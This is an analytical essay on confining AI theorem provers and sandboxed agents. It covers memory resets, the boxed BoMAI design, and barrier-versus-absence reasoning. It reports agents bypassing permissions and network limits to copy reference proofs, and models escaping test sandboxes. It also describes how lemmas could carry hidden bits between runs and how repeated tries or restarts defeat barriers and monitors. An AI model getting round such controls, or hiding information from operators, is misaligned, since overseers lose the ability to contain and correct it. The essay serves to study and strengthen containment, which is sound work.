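Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, build on the same point. They assume a judge, a procedure that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle try every input and judge every output. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 40-character input, at 8 bits per character, has 2³²⁰ possible values,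 or about 10⁹⁶.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to judge each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless dummy output. This works for any system that is certain to halt. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Comparator already gives a theorem prover half of such a judge. It checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether people will be worse off for having it. A proof that some cipher is weak could do harm long after the run that found it, and limiting the run's time does not make that harm predictable.

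In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that halting makes the question decidable only for one finite machine at a time. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI that rewrites itself needs a check that covers all finite machines, because each rewrite produces a different machine. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no such check exists, because no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures.

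For a prover with fixed weights in a fixed container, the relevant guarantee is about one machine. AlphaProof's test-time training is a harder case because it changes the network in the middle of a job. The compute limit still holds, since the meter doesn't depend on the weights, but what the operators learned about the earlier network's behaviour may no longer be true.

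## Clearing memory between problems

A prover can carry information from one problem to the next, for example through test-time training or a file that nobody deleted. Under the third test of inertness, a run must leave nothing behind for later runs. Operators therefore have to reset the prover after each episode, and the reset works only if they know every place where information can survive.

### Where information survives

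| What carries over | What a reset must erase |
|---|---|
| Workspace files | The whole container, including altered copies of Lean or Mathlib and any process still running |
| The agent program's own records | Saved conversations and scratch files, which are often outside the workspace |
| Caches of solved subgoals | Every stored result, including compiled files |
| Growing lemma libraries | Every lemma added during the episode |
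| Notes shared among agents | The notes and every agent's memory of them |
| Weights updated during the job | The changed network and the examples it trained on |
| Published proofs | Copies all over the world, which operators can't erase |

Files are the easiest to clear because they disappear with the container. Caches are easier to overlook because they seem like a harmless way to save time. A cache stores finished work so that a program doesn't have to repeat it. If this lets a run solve a goal in a second that should take an hour, information has carried over from an earlier run.

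When agents share notes, operators need to clear the notes and every agent's conversation at the same time. If they wipe a notebook but leave one agent running, that agent may still have the notes in its conversation and can write them down again.

AlphaProof's weights are fairly simple to reset. Its test-time training always starts from the main trained network and produces a specialist copy, which operators can delete afterwards along with the problem variants and their proofs. Hubert and colleagues report that this training raised the share of problems solved on two benchmarks by 15 percentage points, compared with searching for 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Deleting the copy loses none of that gain, but the next hard problem needs its own training, which can take hundreds of chip-days. If operators train on several target problems at once, what the network learns from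 one can affect its work on another, so the whole group has to count as one run.

Clearing memory between problems makes sense only after a prover's training has finished and its weights are fixed, because training is meant to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), for example, describes a system that stores rare successful proofs until the model has had time to learn from them, and turns recent failures into exercises in repairing a proof.

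Operators can't withdraw a proof once it is published. They can keep it out of the prover's offline library and use a model trained before it appeared, but that means giving up newer and usually better models. Lwin uses the term "runtime blindness" for limits on what an agent can read during a run, and notes that the model may still have read the same material in training. Strictly speaking, no prover whose proofs become public passes the third test. It seems more sensible to treat publication as a decision by the operators, who can at least see what they are releasing.

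### What a run could prepare for a later one

In the simplest case, an attempt that is about to use up its budget saves its partial proof for the next attempt to finish. Operators may want this, although it weakens the cap on each attempt.

An agent is more worrying if it can carry knowledge about its container from one attempt to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could try 5,000 ways to get more compute, only one of them works, and it has time to test 50 per attempt. If every attempt starts from nothing and picks at random, each has a 1% chance of finding the one that works, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each attempt leaves the next a list of everything already tried, the agent is certain to find the one that works by the hundredth attempt.

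A reset reduces the risk of a first success by less than one might hope, but it makes a much bigger difference after that. If notes are kept, every later attempt can use the discovery immediately, whereas without them the next attempt again has a 1% chance of success.

Resets also make earlier tests more informative. Operators who have watched a prover start from a clean container a thousand times have a fair idea of what it will do the next time. They know much less about a prover that starts its thousandth problem with notes from the previous 999.

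### An agent that remembers but has no reason to prepare

Clearing memory takes away a prover's means of helping a later run, but a designer could instead remove its reason to help. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that keeps its entire history from one episode to the next. Its safety is supposed to come from a sealed room and an objective that ends with the episode.

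BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator must press a button that ends the episode, sets the reward for every remaining step to 0, and then opens the door. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward in the current episode.

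Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore not raise its score. It could still have an incentive to gain more power inside the room.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. BoMAI hands control to the mentor for some episodes, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This probability falls towards zero because BoMAI starts with only a finite amount of uncertainty to remove.

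The second result deals with a gap in the argument about the door. The rewards are fixed only in that a computer has stored them, and someone can change a computer's memory. BoMAI might model its reward as whatever number the memory ends up holding, not the number the operator typed. Until someone tampers with the memory, all of BoMAI's experience fits both models. If it settled on the wrong one, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory.

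BoMAI therefore starts with a bias against theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a theory that needs ten extra cells to keep track of the outside world starts with one ten-billionth of the weight it would have without them. The second result is that, as β gets closer to 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually plan only with theories in which its effects on the outside world can't change its current rewards. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the journal version, also counts information that a theory holds in its internal states, since doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

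The proofs need some strong assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world many times over, so nobody could build it.
- Any accurate theory in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one. The evidence is thin: among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.
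- The room really is sealed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

### How far a theorem prover fits the design

AlphaProof's objective is very close to BoMAI's. An episode starts with a statement and ends with a proof or a timeout, and the score depends only on what happens during that episode. The network's weights retain information from earlier episodes, much as BoMAI retains its history, but the formal objective does not reward the network for helping a later episode.

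A prover can improve on BoMAI in one respect. If a checker like Comparator gives the reward, there is no operator in the room to persuade or threaten. BoMAI might give its operator a convincing wrong answer, or threaten harm outside the room unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be credible, because the operator could leave the room and do nothing.

A container usually isolates a system less well than a room designed to block every known signal, because it has more ways out and the language model often runs on another company's servers. Operators can still copy the room's order of events by recording the verdict before they release anything.

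BoMAI's problem with stored rewards can arise in practice with Lean. A Lean source file can run code when someone opens it in an editor. If that person's computer can change the stored verdicts, a submitted proof could alter its own score days after the episode ended. Operators can prevent this by releasing only the exported text, or by storing verdicts where no reader's computer can change them.

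The theorem doesn't carry over to real provers. A neural network doesn't compare every possible theory of the world and penalise those that use too much memory. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode, so there is little reason to expect it to ignore that world to save memory. A model trained on one episode's rewards at a time might still develop longer-term aims. The rule that nothing a run does in the outside world can affect its reward is still worth keeping. Clearing memory is a second protection, in case a model has aims that extend to later episodes anyway.

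### Old answers in the wrong place

The best-documented leak between runs comes from spacecraft control. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), language models designed controllers for tasks such as docking with a target, together with certificates that a separate program could check. One score was an upper limit on docking time, so lower was better.

In a pilot, a coding agent ran in a sandbox that let it read files but not change them. It started in the project directory, where it found the best design from an earlier run and returned it as its own. All 24 numbers matched, and the design scored 9,484 steps. After Jain and colleagues hid the directory, a run with the same random seed scored 24,629 steps, about 2.6 times worse. They excluded the contaminated run.

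The checker did its job, which was to test whether a design had the required property, regardless of where the design came from. The earlier run had produced its permitted output without planning anything, and people had saved that output where a later run could read it. A ban on writing would not have helped, because the later run only needed to read.

An agent started in an empty directory could still open files elsewhere on the machine by their full paths, so Jain and colleagues switched to a sandbox that hides everything except listed files. They then found that the agent program's saved prompts and replies could also carry information over from earlier sessions, so each run now gets its own home directory. They also compare new designs with old winners, which catches exact copies but could miss an old answer that the agent read and changed by a few numbers.

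Lwin found related problems while testing Lean agents. Agents reached reference solutions through a setting that bypassed their permissions, over an open network connection, and by searching the disk for other copies of the benchmark. Some of their proofs were 99% to 100% identical to the reference. A list of forbidden files in the agent's settings had no effect when the agent ran with permissions bypassed, so Lwin moved the restrictions into the operating system. The restrictions now also cover previous outputs and the agent program's scratch files.

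In a test of another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, the network restriction blocked all 425 requests that agents made to public code-hosting sites while working on 26 of the 86 tasks that Lwin audited. Nobody knows whether any of those requests would have led to a solution, and downloading code is a normal thing for a programming agent to try.

Most of these leaks involved answers that people had written, not leftovers from earlier runs. However, Lwin did find one case where the environment wasn't properly reset. Some attempts reused the same directory, and in 5 of 97 cases the proof on disk differed from the one the agent had submitted, which could make a good proof look like a failure. Lwin now uses each directory once and identifies each submission by a hash of its contents.

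Similarity checks can mislead in mathematics because two provers may write the same short proof independently. Lwin therefore treats a close match as a reason to read the transcript, not as proof of copying.

### What long projects would lose

When problems are unrelated, a full reset between them does very little harm. Adding persistent memory, subagents and a to-do list together made no difference on the OEIS conjectures. Jain and colleagues also tested how much models gain from seeing the best designs so far in the same search. In 12 pairs of docking runs, GPT-6 Astra reached a median of 38 steps whether it saw those designs or only the initial ones. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited on a pursuit problem, though it is uncertain by how much.

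Long projects are different. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents formalised the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026. People wrote the one-line goal statement and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. The agents worked on a shared platform where each "card" held one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. The finished proof used 29,511 of these theorems and took about 13 million lines of Lean.

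The agents shared checks, corrections and time estimates as well as finished theorems. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about coefficients, and the second agent abandoned its planned proof. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another had estimated at a few days' work depended on a result the project expected to take months. A shared plan listed estimates of how long the remaining parts would take. If every card had begun with a clean container and no notes, the agents would have repeated many of the same mistakes.

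Other theorems would need continuity too. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is up to 15,000 pages long, across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. No agent is likely to formalise that from scratch in a 72-hour episode.

Such a project can pass the third test if operators count it as one run and reset everything at the end. Until the reset, though, the agents can build on anything any of them has discovered, including facts about their environment. Operators could reduce this by restarting individual agents often and keeping only the shared record, which people can at least inspect. Lwin's system does something similar for reviewing. The agent that writes a proof keeps its memory between rounds, while each reviewer starts fresh and can't see the writer's transcript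 or earlier reviews.

### Carrying over only checked lemmas

A stricter compromise is to delete everything after each episode except the lemmas that the kernel has accepted. The next episode starts with a larger library but no notes, scripts or conversations. This keeps much of what a long project needs, but loses the shared plan and most of the warnings. Warnings survive only if they can be proved as lemmas, as counterexamples can, so a hunch that some approach will take months is lost.

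The kernel makes sure that a lemma is true, but it doesn't limit what other information the lemma can carry. For instance, a prover could add a lemma stating that a particular 1,000-digit number equals itself. The lemma is true but useless, and the choice of number can carry more than 3,300 bits, enough for about 400 characters of text. Even if the prover could only choose from an approved list, picking 10 lemmas out of 1,000 would carry about 78 bits.

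Operators can remove some of this freedom:

- Keep the proofs with the checker and give the next run only the statements. Lwin's search tool already works this way, returning statements without proofs.
- Rename everything by a fixed rule and remove comments.
- Leave out new notation and tactics, which can run code during elaboration.
- Drop lemmas that the final theorem doesn't use. In the Fermat project, this would have removed about 800 of roughly 30,300. A prover can get around it by adding a pointless step that cites the lemma.

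Definitions are harder to handle. A project in a new area of mathematics needs them, but the kernel doesn't check that a definition means what its name suggests. A misleading definition can't make Comparator accept a wrong final theorem, but it can waste a later run's time, and it gives the prover another place to store information.

A growing library also makes a kernel bug more damaging, because later runs can build on a false lemma. If a recheck exposed the lemma, operators would have to discard everything that depended on it.

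The safest version is for people to write all the statements in advance, so that each episode adds only the fact that it proved a particular one. In the Fermat project, the AI chose its own lemmas during an eleven-day run. Writing the 29,511 statements in advance, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

That seems excessive for today's provers. Another copy of the same model would be well placed to read a hidden message, but neither Jain and colleagues nor Lwin reports anything so elaborate. The agents in their tests found complete answers in ordinary files and used them. A library of rewritten statements, kept where the operators know to look, would have been a much less drastic way to prevent that.

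## Whether confinement holds as models grow stronger

Operators can prevent an action by leaving it out of the prover's interface or by blocking attempts to take it. A prover that can only pick theorem labels from a list has no way to send a message, while one with a shell behind a firewall that drops every message can keep trying. Neither gets a message out while the firewall works. Greater capability makes a prover more likely to find a flaw in the firewall, but it doesn't help a prover send a message if all it can do is pick labels.

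### Absent actions and blocked actions

The purest case of safety by absence is the imaginary "logical chess" in Yudkowsky's *Logical game*, where the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. However clever a player becomes, there is nothing to bribe the opponent with. In a real game, a player can offer a bribe or move the pieces while the opponent isn't looking. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that a player could sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Tournament officials try to stop such things, which is safety by barrier.

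Superior intelligence gives very little advantage in a small enough world. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search all its best strategies and can't use its known rules to put firm limits on what someone could achieve there. Richness ranges from logical tic-tac-toe at the low end to the internet and the physical world at the high end.

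A real prover runs on a computer, so even a search that makes only legal moves can use up another program's memory. In practice, an action is absent if nobody built a route to it and the prover could take it only by finding an unintended side effect. This is weaker than the absence in logical chess, but still much better than a barrier, which has to work every time the prover tries something.

Arbital suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence has strategies people can't foresee if its options are more complicated than those of the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, the sealed prover whose only output is a checked verdict. The entry is an unfinished draft and doesn't derive the figure, which therefore deserves little weight. It still shows how early some people expect confinement to become unreliable, since a prover with any useful tools already has more complicated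 options than the oracle.

### What each added tool changes

Adding a tool often turns an absent action into one that something has to block.

| Tool added | Action that was absent before | What now has to prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text Lean tactics, in place of a finite set of steps | Running its own code | The sandbox around Lean |
| A shell | Starting any installed program directly | The container or virtual machine |
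| A site for downloading packages | Contacting another computer | The proxy and the site's own security |
| Live web search | Sending text of its choice to a search company | A filter on queries, if there is one |
| Freedom to start subagents | Putting more processors to work | A meter that counts every agent |
| Notes kept between problems | Influencing later runs | Whoever inspects the notes |

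The largest of these steps are giving an agent its first ability to run code and its first connection to the outside. A Lean prover usually doesn't need an outside connection, but it can hardly work without running code. Once an agent has a shell, another installed program adds little, because the agent could have written something similar.

*Rich domain* recommends flagging every point where a safety argument assumes that an agent has few strategies. Operators of a prover could list the actions they believe are unavailable to it and review the list whenever someone adds a tool. The list would be tedious to maintain, but engineers tend to add tools one at a time, for good reasons. Without a list, nobody may notice that a safety argument about a tree search no longer applies to the agent that replaced it.

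### Evidence from the summer of 2026

An internal general-purpose model at OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during other tasks, the same model got around sandbox restrictions where earlier models had stopped.

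OpenAI attributes this to persistence. It built the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model often kept looking for a way past an obstacle when earlier models would have returned to the user. Proving a hard theorem takes the same persistence. Mathematical skill at this level now comes in general-purpose agents, so an operator who wants the skill also gets an agent that can do many other things.

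The report is not evidence that proving theorems makes a system try to escape. The model was not a mathematics-only system, and the failures did not occur while it was working on the conjecture. In the case OpenAI describes most fully, the model had two conflicting instructions about where to send its results and followed the wrong one; it was not trying to get more compute. The reason for the failure doesn't affect whether the run was inert, but it matters for predicting what a different system would do. A search program limited to a finite set of proof steps could not have made the same attempts, however long it ran.

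Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents had left test environments, and that the European Commission plans to investigate both companies. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked them for information.

Anthropic's incidents show a different weakness: people wrongly assumed that the test environment had no internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the environment. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Operators can catch simple mistakes of this kind by trying to reach an outside address from inside the container before every run, and refusing to start if the connection succeeds.

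### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A small chance of failure can become a large one if a prover keeps trying. If one try at a barrier succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ

With a one-in-a-million chance per try and a million tries, np is 1 and the result is about 63%.

A large team of agents can make a million tries much sooner than one agent can. The table assumes the same one-in-a-million chance and one try per minute.

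| Run | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for 72 hours | 4,320 | 0.4% |
| 100 agents for 72 hours | 432,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 52.8 million | Practically certain |

The last row has the size and length of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, but nothing suggests that those agents spent their time testing the barrier. Agents working on a proof would spend nearly all their time on mathematics. If they spent only one minute in a thousand testing the barrier, the 10,000 agents would make 52,800 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 5%. To keep that chance below 1% even if the agents spent every minute on the barrier, the operators would need a barrier that fails less than once in five billion tries, a rate that nobody can establish by testing.

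Greater capability can raise both the number of tries, n, and the chance of finding a flaw on each try, p. If both rise tenfold, np rises a hundredfold, and a risk of 0.1% becomes about 9.5%.

If an action is absent, p is zero and the number of tries doesn't matter. Operators can't be completely sure that an action is absent, so suppose there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked some route to it. A stronger prover is more likely to find the route if it exists, but no amount of trying can push the risk above 1%, whereas the formula for a barrier has no such ceiling.

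Real tries are not independent, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. An agent that repeats one failed idea a million times has in effect made only one try. If a container has no flaw that a given model can exploit, more tries don't help. But an agent that learns from its failures does better than the formula predicts.

### When layers multiply

The usual response to an unreliable barrier is to add another behind it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much this can help. If ten safety measures each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. But if they always fail in the same circumstances, they protect no better than a single measure, and all ten will fail together one time in ten.

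Multiplying the failure rates of two layers understates the risk if even a few of their flaws are shared. Suppose each layer fails once in a thousand tries and the prover must defeat both at once. If the failures are independent, the combined chance is one in a million per try, and the prover has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries. If there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance per try that a single flaw defeats both layers, that rises to about 64%. A container could realistically have such a flaw because its namespaces, filters and memory limits all depend on the same Linux kernel. Proof checkers have the same problem, since the false Collatz disproof passed two separately written proof-checking kernels.

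Even without shared flaws, two layers can give less protection than multiplying their odds suggests, because an agent that gets past the first may be able to stay there while it works on the second. On average it then needs 1,000 tries for each layer, or 2,000 in total, rather than a million. Resetting the environment restores part of the benefit by sending the agent back to the start. An agent that keeps its progress has about a 26% chance of getting past both layers in 1,000 tries. If the operators rebuild everything after every 100 tries, that chance falls to between 4% and 5%.

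Combining environment-level restrictions with training makes sense because the two can fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making a model safe, most of them forms of training, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of their weaknesses. They leave monitoring and similar controls out of the comparison, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently. A sandbox, for instance, can fail because of a flaw in the Linux kernel, which doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Still, one of the shared weaknesses they list is a sudden jump in capability, which could defeat a sandbox and a training method at the same time.

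### Expecting every barrier to fail

Some researchers think no barrier will hold against a system much smarter than its designers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an assessment that most researchers on the subject consider confinement impossible to maintain. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", since a system that lets no information out is useless.

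The best argument for this position is that designers can only block the escape routes they recognise, and a much smarter system might use one that depends on facts nobody has discovered. Arbital gives the example of showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house with river water, but they lacked the physics to recognise that the sketched device would also cool it. People are also part of the barrier. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI, tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often.

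The argument seems sound for a sufficiently superior system with a rich set of actions, though it doesn't specify how superior the system has to be. It also becomes much weaker as the interface narrows. A system can't persuade people to do anything through a checker's verdict on a theorem they chose themselves, and Arbital's *Boxed AI* makes roughly the same exception. Mathematicians can use correct verdicts, so a system limited to giving them wouldn't be pointless, contrary to Chalmers's alternative.

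*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, draws a more constructive conclusion. It predicts that malicious AI systems will find and exploit the weaknesses of any safeguard that lacks a mathematical proof of safety. But a machine-checked proof can be trusted regardless of its source, so people could use powerful provers to help build safeguards that other AI systems can't break.

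Proving a barrier correct would be a great improvement, since repeated attempts can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But the proof covers a mathematical description of the barrier, and the prover runs on the actual implementation. The proofs about the compression program lean-zip were correct, yet the Lean runtime beneath it still had a memory error. Proof would reduce the number of places where a barrier can fail, but operators would still have to worry about the hardware and the proof's assumptions.

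### Keeping the prover in its domain

Others expect a prover with a narrow set of actions to stay in its domain even when it becomes far better than any mathematician. They add to the formal-moves reply the claim that a system trained only on formal mathematics, perhaps on problems it generated itself, has no reason to know that operating systems exist, since the axioms of arithmetic contain no information about them.

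*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* suggests a way to hide the world from a prover even when the questions are about the world. The operators translate each question into a puzzle about matching two networks of dots and lines, then shuffle the labels at random. The prover sees only the shuffled puzzle, and the operators translate its answer back. The prover can't easily choose an answer for the effects it would have on the world if it can't tell what the question was about.

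The post's translation assumes that any problem with quickly checkable answers can become a puzzle about matching two whole networks exactly, which nobody has shown. A puzzle about finding one network inside another would work instead. The post also admits that if many questions contain the same large body of text, such as all of Wikipedia, a clever enough solver might recognise the repeated pattern and decode it despite the shuffling. A commenter objected that the solver's hardware is part of the world, so the solver's behaviour can affect the hardware whether or not the solver understands the question.

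The post proposes to deal with provers that strategically withhold proofs by shutting down any prover that gives up more than 1% of the time. On open conjectures, this rule would eliminate every current system. Even the best model on the OEIS benchmark failed on more than half of the problems, presumably without strategically withholding proofs.

This position seems right for a prover with a finite set of proof steps and no knowledge of computers. Such a prover is about as safe as software gets, and making it better at mathematics wouldn't change that much. But fewer and fewer of the best provers fit this description. General language models, whose knowledge includes computers, have overtaken specialised searches like AlphaProof on open problems. Nobody has measured how good a prover could become at research mathematics without that general knowledge, so the loss in ability from withholding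 it is unknown and may be large.

### Limited use and the ability to pause

A third group of researchers would accept imperfect barriers, watch closely and stop when something goes wrong. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argues that containment can reduce risk during development even if it wouldn't hold forever, and that developers should build it early, while they can still recover if their first attempt fails.

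OpenAI followed this approach with its long-running model. After the failures, it paused access for the limited number of internal users who had the model. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The company argues that checking actions one by one is not enough, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

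A monitor makes repeated escape attempts less likely to succeed, because each attempt may be caught. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. Without a monitor, an agent that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting out. Even a monitor that detects only one attempt in 20, and stops the run when it does, cuts the agent's chance of getting out first to about 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2%. But if the operators restart the same agent after every alarm, 500 restarts bring the chance back to 63%, so a pause is useful mainly because it gives people time to change something before the next run.

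The approach depends on someone noticing a breach. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A pause also can't retrieve what has already left the sandbox. In one of OpenAI's cases, the company quickly withdrew what its model had published, but other people had already seen it and built on it. A more capable model may also be better at both passing a barrier and avoiding a monitor, which would make breaches more likely and detection less likely.

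Limited use with monitoring looks like the most practical approach for current provers, provided they stay cut off from the network and the monitor only has to guard the access they still have. It becomes a poor choice if a single unnoticed failure could do lasting damage.

### Which mathematics needs live tools

Restrictions also weaken because people remove them. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often performance, and note that developers have more reason to skip safety measures as the tax rises. For example, building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would be safe, but too many people would refuse. For a prover, the tax depends on the kind of mathematics.

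| Work | What it needs during the run | Live connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a stated conjecture | Lean, Mathlib, perhaps computer algebra | No |
| Formalising a research paper | The same, with the paper and space for new definitions | No |
| Formalising a very large proof | Many agents and a shared record | No, only links among the agents |
| Finding out whether a theorem is new | The latest literature | Yes, but it can wait until the run ends |
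| Developing a theory with a mathematician | Conversation | Yes |

Most of this work can be done inside the container if more material is available there. *AIProver* (2026) notes that research mathematics involves long chains of definitions and lemmas that are often missing from Mathlib. A prover can build these inside the container. Before the run, operators could copy in the papers it starts from, even one as long as the complete proof of a result on the stability of black holes, which runs to well over 2,000 pages. Extra papers and subagents added little in tests on sequence conjectures, so confinement seems to be a small handicap for a prover that only has to settle stated problems.

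Novelty is a harder case for confinement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) lists criteria for an agent that makes discoveries on its own, including the ability to tell whether a theorem is new. It defines "new" as not easily provable from what the agent already knows, which the agent can judge offline. Checking whether a theorem is new to mathematicians requires recent papers, but a person, or a search program that never communicates with the prover, can do this afterwards. Some compute is wasted if the theorem turns out to be known.

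Conversation has no such substitute. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that the creative core of mathematics is finding and understanding concepts, and that mathematicians use proof to validate their discoveries. Someone who shares that view will want to question the prover, see its failed attempts and suggest new definitions. The prover would then produce more output and have more chances to influence a person.

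Convenience may be a stronger pressure than any of these needs. A company that already has a general-purpose agent with web access will find it easier to give that agent a theorem than to maintain a separate sealed system. Outsiders can't easily tell which it chose. *AIProver* notes that the Navier–Stokes and Fermat projects reportedly used models that are not public, so nobody else can cross-check the process.

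Klainerman, who worked on the black hole proof, wants an academic consortium to provide powerful AI tools with enforceable guarantees that protect mathematicians' unpublished ideas. His concern is about the companies, not about a prover escaping, and a sealed container doesn't address it while the model runs on a company's servers. A consortium that ran the model on its own machines could keep those ideas confidential. It would also remove the connection to the company's servers, which is the widest channel out of most sealed runs.
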